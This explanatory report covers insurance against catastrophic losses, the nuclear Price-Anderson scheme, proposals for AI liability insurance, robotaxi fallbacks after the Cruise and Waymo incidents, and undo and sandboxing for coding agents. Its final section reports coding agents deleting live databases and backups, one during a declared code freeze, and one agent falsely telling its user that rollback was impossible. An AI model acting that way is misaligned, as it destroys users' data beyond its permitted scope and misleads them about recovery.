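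Whether it does depends partly on the premium. Suppose the owner of the machine whose failure costs £10 million has total wealth of £11 million and values every doubling of wealth equally, a common way to model risk aversion. The table shows the most this owner would pay for a year of each measure. When insured, the owner has full cover at a premium equal to the expected loss. A fixed premium stays the same whether or not the owner takes the measure, while a tracking premium falls if the measure reduces the expected loss.

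| Measure | Uninsured | Fixed premium | Tracking premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the chance of failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | £24,000 | £0 | £9,000 |
| Cut the loss from £10 million to £1 million, at a 1 in 1,000 chance | £25,000 | £0 | £9,000 |
| Cut the chance of failure from 90 to 80 percent | £255,000 | £0 | £1 million |
| Cut the loss from £10 million to £9 million, at a 90 percent chance | £990,000 | £0 | £900,000 |

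When failure is rare, insurance makes the owner less willing to pay for either prevention or mitigation, even with a tracking premium. An uninsured owner would pay about £25,000 to reduce the expected loss by £9,000, because the measure also protects against near-ruin. An insured owner already has that protection, so the measure is worth only the £9,000 it saves on the premium. When failure is very likely, insurance with a tracking premium almost quadruples the amount the owner would pay for prevention but still slightly reduces the amount for mitigation.

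The zeros are an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several ways insurers can reduce it. They can make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover anyone who doesn't take certain precautions. All of these cost the insurer money, and charging careless customers more works only if the insurer can identify them.

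An uninsured company can also be careless if it couldn't pay for the harm it might do. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If the machine's failure would do £10 million of damage to the neighbours, but the owner has only £1 million, the owner's expected loss is £1,000 a year instead of £10,000. Cutting the chance of failure tenfold would reduce the total expected loss by £9,000 a year, but the owner would save only £900 of that. A law requiring full insurance, with a premium that tracks the risk, would give the owner a reason to spend up to £9,000 a year on prevention. Compulsory insurance can therefore increase care, even though insurance also creates moral hazard.

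### The Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s, American power companies were wary of building nuclear reactors because a bad accident could cost far more than they could pay. Insurers pooled their money in 1956 and offered $60 million of cover. This was at least four times what they had offered any other American industry, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress written for the nuclear regulator.

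The insurers had good reasons not to offer more. There were only a few reactors, they had no useful accident history, and a single accident might cause an enormous loss. A car insurer, by contrast, can estimate next year's claims from past ones because it has many customers who have fairly frequent, moderate accidents.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to get reactors built and to make sure money would be available for victims. The Act limited liability for one accident to $560 million. Private insurers would provide the first $60 million and the government the other $500 million.

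Today the money for an accident at a large reactor comes mostly from the owners of other reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these amounts:

| Source of money | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the reactor's site | $500 million |
| Owners of all 95 reactors in the shared pool, at up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
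| A 5 percent surcharge on those owners | $0.75 billion |
| Total, which is also the cap on liability | About $16.3 billion |

The owners pay into the shared pool only if an accident costs more than $500 million. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. If the damage exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to pay more, and the Act doesn't say where that money would come from. In 2024 Congress extended the regulator's authority to bring new reactors into the scheme by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

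The scheme grew stronger as the industry grew. Congress created the shared pool in 1975, and by 1982 it had enough reactors to replace the government's $500 million in coverage. But the pool shrinks when reactors close, and the number of reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020. The private layer has not kept up with inflation, and the $450 million that insurers offered in 2019 was worth less than the $60 million they offered in 1957.

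The scheme's largest test was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return whatever they didn't spend, and families sent back several thousand dollars, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. No accident has required money from the shared pool, so nobody knows how well it would work.

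### Subsidy or safety incentive?

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it reduces the industry's insurance costs and protects it from part of the cost of the worst accidents. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radioactive material, at more than $200 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a similar accident at three American reactors would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion, because the cap applies to each reactor separately. Taxpayers or victims would have to bear any damage above that limit.

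Supporters answer that victims might get less compensation under ordinary law, and get it later. A power company without the scheme might go bankrupt. Under the Act, victims of a severe release don't have to prove that anyone was at fault, and the scheme has cost taxpayers very little so far.

Supporters can also argue that the insurers make reactors safer. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 23 insurance companies in 2019, provides all the private liability cover. The pool's *Engineering* explains that its engineers inspect the reactors to help set premiums. Its *Engineering for Safety* adds that they recommend ways to reduce "the probability and consequences of loss". Their work may therefore encourage both prevention and mitigation.

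The premiums track safety to some extent. The pool raises or lowers each reactor's premium based on its operating history, including its releases of radioactive material and its record with the regulator. Trout reports that these adjustments correlate with the regulator's findings and with the industry's private safety index. But Arceneaux and colleagues say that a reactor's size and location usually affect the premium most, and an owner can't easily change either once the reactor is built.

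Premiums are also small. In 2025 the average for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.2 percent of the cover. Insurers put about three-quarters of liability premiums into a reserve and return part of it after ten years if the industry has had few claims. They returned 92 percent of the 2008 reserve. Because refunds depend on the whole industry's claims, a careful owner shares the benefit of its care with careless owners.

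Insurers may have judged the overall risk better than the government did. A 1981 study that Trout cites calculated that premiums implied serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the best-known government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But insurers also charge more when they are uncertain, so a high premium doesn't necessarily mean they estimated the risk better.

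The shared pool gives owners another reason to care about safety, since a severe accident at any reactor could cost each owner up to $166 million for every reactor it owns. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share good practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), the institute once got a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by telling the company's board and the regulator about warnings the company had ignored. That pressure probably did more for safety than a slightly lower premium would have. The industry also had a strong regulator, which still requires a reasonable balance between preventing core damage and containing it, however well insured the owner is.

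### Insurers exclude AI

For years, companies' ordinary insurance covered many losses from AI because the policies didn't mention it. Insurers call this "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses they found in ordinary policies about twenty years ago. According to Trout, brokers in 2025 still expected existing policies to cover most of the AI problems seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations.

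The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover businesses when they injure people or damage property. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one exclusion, form CG 40 47, applies to injury and damage "arising out of" any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code.

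Lyons expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. For example, if a company uses AI to draft a ladder's instructions and a customer falls, a court might have to decide whether the injury arose out of the AI or the ladder.

By August 2026, there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no state-licensed insurer sold a product to replace the lost cover, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies. But many insurers had still not addressed AI at all. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) described a warning that failing to address AI could also lead to disputed claims.

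Many companies may not know they have lost cover. Erin Kenneally says that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies haven't bought separate AI policies. She has a commercial interest in the problem because her company wants to help insurers price AI risks (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*), but the count of exclusions supports her.

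Some insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering one through insurers at Lloyd's of London. It covers companies that are sued because an AI tool performed worse than expected. Insurers have published little about claims paid under such policies, so it is hard to know how the policies will work after a large loss.

Insurance for AI catastrophes is scarce. Ordinary policies almost always exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. After talking to insurers in 2025, Trout thought a few might offer the leading developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent of the limit, or $12 million to $20 million for $200 million of cover. Per dollar of cover, this is about 30 to 45 times what the owner of a single reactor pays. Trout expected the market to fail if developers needed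 much more than $500 million of cover.

### Ten thousand policies and one model

AI losses are difficult to insure because insurers have little history to help price them, and because AI can cause correlated losses, which tend to occur together because they share a cause. Lyons gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole batch of defective products before anyone noticed and cause thousands of identical claims.

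Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance of a £1 million claim this year. It should expect 100 claims, or £100 million. The standard deviation measures how much claims typically differ from the expected amount. For a single policy, it is £1 million × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about £99,500.

If the claims are independent, the standard deviation of total claims on all 10,000 policies is √10,000, or 100, times that of a single policy. That is about £10 million, so total claims are very unlikely to exceed £140 million. But if every pair of claims has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is √(1 + 9,999 × 0.1), or about 31.6, times as large as in the independent case. That is about £315 million, more than three times the expected total.

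A correlation of 0.1 here means that once one customer has a claim, the chance that any other particular customer has one rises from 1 percent to about 11 percent.

Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results more predictable, but this works much less well when losses are correlated.

| Policies | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation at a correlation of 0.1 |
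|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1 million | £1 million | £3.3 million |
| 10,000 | £100 million | £10 million | £315 million |
| 1,000,000 | £10 billion | £100 million | £31.5 billion |

If claims are independent, the standard deviation of total claims falls from 100 percent of expected claims to 1 percent as the insurer sells more policies. With a correlation of 0.1 between claims, it never falls below about 300 percent.

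Many companies build their products on the same few AI models. An insurer that sells policies to a hospital, a bank and a chain of shops might have spread its risk less than it thinks, because if all three use the same model, a single fault or bad update could affect them together. A more popular model could therefore make the insurer's losses more correlated even if the model made fewer mistakes.

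One way to get a correlation of 0.1 is for the shared model to have a serious fault about one year in 11. In that year, about 1,090 of the 10,000 customers have a claim, which costs the insurer £1.09 billion. Nobody has a claim in the other ten years, so the average cost is still £100 million a year.

An insurer that collected £120 million a year would have £1.2 billion after ten quiet years, enough to pay for the fault. But the fault is just as likely in the first year, when the insurer has only £120 million. It therefore needs about £1 billion from investors or other insurers before it starts.

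Even if the insurer knows the correlation, it can't tell how bad the worst year could be. Suppose instead that 50 customers have claims in an ordinary year and 2,080 in a bad year, which happens about once in 41 years. The average and the correlation are the same as before, but the bad year now costs £2.08 billion. To know how much capital it needs, the insurer has to know which customers share a model and how that model could fail.

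Insurers can limit their own losses by capping what they pay for each error. Trout gives the example of a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits against one company. If the policy pays at most $5 million per error, the insurer owes no more than $5 million for all 50. The cap does little to limit the insurer's losses if the same fault affects 10,000 companies with separate policies. The insurer could add a cap across all its customers, but each customer would then have less cover when many of them needed it at once.

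Cyber insurance gives some reason to think that insurers can survive correlated technology losses. The NotPetya attack of 2017 spread between many companies and caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums. A faulty CrowdStrike software update in 2024 doesn't seem to have raised premiums much. But Trout attributes cyber insurers' profits partly to exclusions and low coverage limits for catastrophes, which left some of the largest possible losses with their customers.

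### Applying the nuclear precedent to AI

Trout has proposed copying much of the nuclear scheme for AI. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argued that the developers of the most capable models should be solely liable for certain catastrophes, whether or not they were careless. Like reactor owners, they would have to carry insurance, and a cap would limit their liability. Part of Trout's argument was that, under competition, the developers that grow fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the risks. A premium would make them pay for those risks before an accident.

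Trout set out a more detailed version in 2025 while working for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a financial interest in AI insurance but didn't fund the research. The proposal would require only a few leading developers to buy cover, of perhaps $2 billion or more each, and the policies couldn't contain the usual exclusions for catastrophes. Developers also couldn't buy the cover from a subsidiary that insured nobody else, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent.

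Since private insurers probably wouldn't offer that much, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't form one, the government could make existing insurers provide the cover jointly. Either way, a single insurer would have a strong reason to study AI catastrophes and pay for safety research.

A shared pool would be harder to build for AI than it was for reactors. If five developers had to provide the same $15 billion as the owners of 95 reactors, each would owe $3 billion after an accident. Large technology companies could probably pay that, but Trout doubted in 2025 that smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could cover a very large liability. An accident might also damage every developer's business just when they all had to pay.

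Other critics doubt that insurers could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff point to cyber insurers, who have struggled to price the risks of individual companies. Trout accepts that AI risks would be hard to price but replies that insurers can require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do when they insist on a second login step. Even a crude premium based on a company's size could discourage developers from releasing products too widely. But if careful and careless developers of the same size pay the same premium, it gives neither a reason to be more careful, as the fixed-premium column showed.

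A more basic problem with the nuclear comparison, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), is that people may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each kind needs. Investigators can usually identify the source of a radioactive release. But if a criminal uses an AI model to plan an attack, the model, the criminal and the victim's poor security may all have contributed.

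*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for AI losses too large for private insurers to pay. Developers would have to pay a fee each time they trained a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on computing power and on experts' estimates of the risk, which the government would collect in regular surveys.

Developers know a lot about the risks but would have a reason to understate them. Trout's solution uses a scoring method that pays respondents more when their answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect only 10 percent of the group to call a disaster likely, but 30 percent do, that 30 percent earn more. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if they expect nearly everyone else to do the same. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when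 setting its fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they liked, and the government would add more when a project had many backers. Under the matching formula, a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project with $1 million from one developer gets nothing extra. If four developers give $250,000 each, the total is (4 × √250,000)², or $4 million, so the government adds $3 million.

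Trout criticises the fees that the American government once charged reactor owners for its share of the cover. Each fee was a plant's maximum power multiplied by a fixed number, so it couldn't reward careful operation. Trout's own scheme could have the same flaw. If its survey of outside experts covers only models of a given size, careful and careless developers of those models will pay the same fee. To avoid this, the survey would have to cover individual developers, and the experts might not know enough about them to answer.

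Government cover can also create moral hazard. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, and many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply until the government agreed to share future losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits this loss-sharing programme with bringing insurers back, but calls it "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it led to moral hazard. The episode shows how quickly cover can disappear after a catastrophe. A company that has cut back on prevention because it is insured may be unable to renew its policy when it most needs cover.

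### Losses that no policy can cover

An insurer can pay only as much as it has or can get from others. Trout estimates that even the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion to spare for unexpected claims, but they had sold perhaps $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover. This is normally safe because only a few customers have large claims in any one year, but insurers would be unable to pay every claim if a single cause led to enough large ones at once.

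A government can borrow and tax, so it can pay for much larger losses than a private insurer can. But Trout notes that governments couldn't pay for human extinction either. A fee might still make developers more careful about that risk, but it would be a tax on the risk, with no prospect of a payout.

Money also can't replace everything that people lose. In 1977 Cook and Graham extended Ehrlich and Becker's theory to irreplaceable things, meaning those with no perfect substitute for sale. People may buy little insurance on such things but pay a great deal to protect them. Parents, for instance, may spend almost everything they have to keep a child safe but have no reason to insure the child's life for a large sum, because money would be little use to them if the child died.

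Britain's safety regulator values preventing a death at about £1 million. That figure is meant for small risks to many people, and few would accept it in exchange for certain death. Life insurance can't compensate a worker who dies, though it can keep the worker's family in their home.

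## Driverless cars that stop when something goes wrong

A car can usually stop when something goes wrong, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Driverless car companies rely on this. When a sensor breaks or the software can't handle a situation, the car stops or pulls over until someone can help. The companies can tolerate many kinds of fault instead of preventing them, as long as stopping does little harm.

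Engineers call the stopped state a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) defines it as a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle reaches "in order to reduce the risk of a crash" when it can't complete a trip. An earlier version that year used a stronger definition, a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) notes that the risk in this condition need not be minimal.

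A stopped car is an obstacle, so stopping, unlike cutting the power to an overheating chemical tank, is not always safe. The danger depends on where the car stops. A standard from ISO (2024) therefore distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the shoulder, but it gives test procedures only for the two simplest kinds, both in the lane.

Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors, designed its cars to stop in different ways depending on the fault. Its report on the accident described below listed five "degraded states" (Cruise, 2024).

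| State | Fault | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip under tighter limits, then returns for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering away from places such as intersections |
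| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

With a worse fault, the car stops sooner and has less choice about where.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

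The new rules use the more accurate term "mitigated risk condition". Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, whether in a lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. The rules specify when a car must reach this state. Manufacturers decide how it gets there and where it stops, and must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026).

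### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a Cruise car with nobody in it. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it reached her. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped less than two seconds later.

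After stopping, a Cruise robotaxi stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then tried to pull over and dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, traced the second movement to the software's mistake about where the car had hit her. The software's response to a collision depended partly on the location of the impact. A frontal impact here would have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified the collision as a side impact. That led to a milder response, moving to the outermost lane and stopping there.

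To locate the impact, the software checked where it had last tracked the object the car had hit. Just before the collision, the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the neighbouring lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even the milder response should have left it where it was. But Cruise's map marked the edge of that lane incorrectly, and the car drove on to find an acceptable place to stop.

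Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, so checks for broken parts gave no reason to stop the manoeuvre before it began. The software's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian made no difference, because as a precaution it responded to a collision with any object that wasn't a vehicle as if the object were a pedestrian. It worked as designed but misjudged where she was.

Pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane, but it is very dangerous when a person is under the car. A fallback has to be safe in the situation the failure produces, which may differ from the one its designers imagined. Cruise's choice of fallback also relied on the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. The 737 MAX had a similar weakness, since the sensor fault that triggered its software also distracted the pilots who were supposed to correct the software.

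A cruder safeguard did limit the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the wheels stopped turning in step. Although the car still had not detected anyone underneath, it treated the mismatch as a fault of its own and stopped. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the car should have waited for a person to look before moving. Remote staff in Arizona connected to it within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over. A short wait would probably have kept the car from dragging the woman. It might not have, though, because the company first classed the accident as minor based on what the remote staff had reported. Koopman suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars, which had stalled and blocked traffic, may have pushed the company towards moving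 quickly.

Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. According to Connected Automated Driving, a January 2026 draft of the UN rules requires a driverless system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", a standard Cruise's car would not have met.

### What the accident cost Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, saying that the company had not disclosed the dragging. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Cruise's managers had planned to play a video without explaining it, but a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise also hired, did not find that the company had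 set out to mislead regulators, but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later and then recalled the software in 950 cars. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its workforce. The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, as Smart Cities Dive reported. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Koopman thinks the company's handling of the accident did more to shut down its operations than the accident itself.

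The technical fix was fairly simple. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) described an update that would have kept the car stationary. Cruise also estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident. At those rates, the chance of such a collision in that distance was about 5 to 40 percent, so Cruise was either somewhat unlucky or had underestimated the risk.

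### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has its cars request confirmation from a person in some uncertain situations. This is roughly what Koopman wanted from Cruise, but it caused a different problem for Waymo on 20 December 2025.

A power cut that day affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Up to 130,000 customers lost electricity, and traffic lights stopped working at many intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

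Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes they also send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. In Waymo's account, which CleanTechnica (2025) reprinted, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but the power cut caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

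To see how a backlog can grow out of control, suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each of which requests help once every five hours, and an operator takes one minute to answer each request. The 200 requests an hour keep three or four operators busy, so the company employs ten to be safe.

Then the traffic signals go dark. Each moving car now reaches one every five minutes and asks for help at one in ten of them, or 1.2 times an hour. Ten operators can answer 600 requests an hour, which is enough to keep only 500 cars moving. The other 500 are stopped in the street, and each waits about 50 minutes for an answer.

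Stopping to ask for help may be the safest choice for each of those cars, but it is much less safe when half the fleet does it at once. The company had three times the staff it needed for an ordinary day, but it had assumed that cars would need help at different times. (An insurer makes the same mistake if it treats customers who share an AI model as independent risks.) A fallback therefore has to be safe even when every vehicle uses it at once.

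Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some of Waymo's robotaxis were also blocking each other. To clear such a jam, remote staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

The stalled cars also worsened congestion around the hundreds of police and fire crews who were directing traffic by hand, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The city's emergency managers had advised residents to stay at home. Waymo's share of the delays is hard to separate from the delays that the dark traffic signals would have caused anyway.

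Waymo had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Normal service resumed by Sunday evening. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company then announced a software update to help the cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", along with better emergency procedures and new training for first responders.

The update makes sense because, in the example, halving the number of requests would be just enough to let all 1,000 cars keep moving. But a car that sends fewer requests relies more on its own reading of the intersection, and Cruise's car acted on a wrong reading with high confidence. Waymo has to balance the danger of a car acting on a mistake against the danger of stopped cars filling a street. More remote staff would ease that conflict, though most of them would have little to do on a normal day.

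### The crash records

Driverless cars have a very good safety record so far. Over more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than expected of human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. Waymo (2026) had earlier reported 94 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles, and its online dashboard put that difference at 47 crashes.

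| Crashes, regardless of fault | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury, 270 million miles | 1,025 | 185 |
| Serious injury or worse, 220 million miles | 50 | 3 |

The improvement has lasted as the fleet has grown. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and Quartz (2026) reported a 93 percent reduction over 220 million miles.

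With only three serious crashes to count, the true reduction could be between about 82 and 99 percent, allowing for chance alone. Quartz also noted that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has mapped in advance. Even so, the cars have spared people from injury, and that benefit would have been lost under a rule that kept driverless cars off the road until their makers had prevented every fault.

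The record doesn't isolate the effect of the fallback, because the cars also avoid crashes by driving carefully. One bad fallback could also make an average this good much worse. At the rate Cruise estimated, its pull-over flaw would have led to between 2 and 22 collisions with a risk of serious injury over 220 million miles, a distance in which Waymo's cars had about three serious crashes from all causes.

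A crash rate also leaves out most of what went wrong in the power cut. A car that blocks an intersection for an hour counts as safe by this measure if nothing hits it, even if an ambulance is stuck behind it.

### What regulators could ask for

The UN rules may have a similar gap. SAE (2026), an engineers' association that sets standards for the car industry, pointed out in April 2026 that the draft required manufacturers to report when a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to, but not when it reached one in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. The draft also didn't define an unsafe place to stop.

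The regulation restricts unreasonable disruption of traffic, but the proposed guidance on this, as GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises it, mainly clarifies that ordinary driving, such as slowing down for traffic lights, is allowed. The working group behind the rules listed remote assistance among the subjects the first version leaves out.

After the power cut, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. An earthquake might cut the power, block the roads and fill the streets with ambulances at the same time. Companies can't rehearse that on public roads, but they could simulate a fleet in which every car sends a request for help within the same few minutes, and count how many streets remain open to a fire engine.

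## Coding agents and the ability to undo their mistakes

Mistakes in software are often easier to undo than mistakes on the road. If an AI agent breaks a program, its user can usually return to the version from ten minutes ago. A robotaxi that makes a mistake can stop, but it can't undo what it has already done. Coding agents are probably the strongest everyday case for tolerating AI failures instead of preventing them.

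Programmers already had the tools needed to limit and undo agents' mistakes, because people make mistakes too. Version control systems such as Git save each version of a project's files, so people can go back to an earlier one. A staging copy is a duplicate of a website or database where people can test changes without affecting customers, who use the live or "production" version. Rollback means returning a system to an earlier saved state. Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions that the task requires, so an agent that adjusts a website's fonts doesn't get the password to the customer database.

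Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 tasks that would each take the developer an hour. The agent works on a copy of the code and gets 20 of the tasks wrong. The developer spends ten minutes checking each result, or about 17 hours, and then redoes the 20 failures by hand. The total is about 37 hours instead of 100. Even if the agent got half the tasks wrong, the total would be only about 67 hours. The developer must catch the bad results, and the agent must not be able to damage anything except the copy, but the developer doesn't need to know why the agent fails.

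### GoEx

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed designing AI agents around this idea. People usually checked a model's code or commands before running them, but code is hard to understand. Patil and colleagues argued that it is often easier to let the agent act and then check the result, though they accepted that checking the process might be better for something like an audit report. To make it safe for the agent to act first, they proposed "undo" for actions the user can reverse and "damage confinement" for the rest.

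Their software, GoEx, could undo a database change in two ways. It could hold the change as provisional until the user accepted it, which guarantees that the user can cancel it but slows the database down. Or it could make the change immediately and have the AI model write a command to reverse it. The second method is faster, but the model might get the reversal wrong, so GoEx first tried the change and its reversal on a small mock database, which the model also wrote. Unlike the first method, this one therefore relied heavily on the same model whose mistakes it was meant to fix.

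GoEx's damage confinement was cruder. It checked which service the user's request mentioned and gave the agent access only to that one. An agent asked to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, couldn't access the user's bank account, but it could still send the wrong message.

Coding tools now have stronger versions of both ideas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which describes how OpenAI's Codex works in an isolated environment, with no network access by default and permission to edit files only in the current project. Anthropic's Claude Code can restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic argues that both restrictions are needed, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted access to one to get around the restriction on the other.

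The companion report's first principle is least privilege. Permissions should fit the agent's current task and change when the task changes, and the agent should need explicit authorisation to get more.

Researchers are also working on better forms of undo. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's working memory and its computing environment to an earlier point, but keeps a record of what went wrong so the agent can try something else. Before allowing an action, *POLAR* (2026) looks for a way to reverse it. Such features are still uncommon in agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of these agents, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that the ability to undo effects outside the agent, such as payments, is even rarer.

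### The Replit incident

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody should change anything, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025).

The agent then told Lemkin that rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin later posted that "the rollback did work", LatestLY reported. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes.

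The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. The rollback worked even though the agent had said it wouldn't. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, so people need to be able to find out what they can restore without relying on the agent that caused the damage.

Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones. It also improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

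### Losing the backups too

Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses, lost his database and its backups in February 2026. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old laptop, so Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates.

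Grigorev noticed, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old file across. The agent started using that file, which listed his live course platform, and then ran Terraform's "destroy" command. This deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The agent had advised him to keep the two websites separate, but he had combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

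PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident on 24 April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent had been working on the staging copy. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage.

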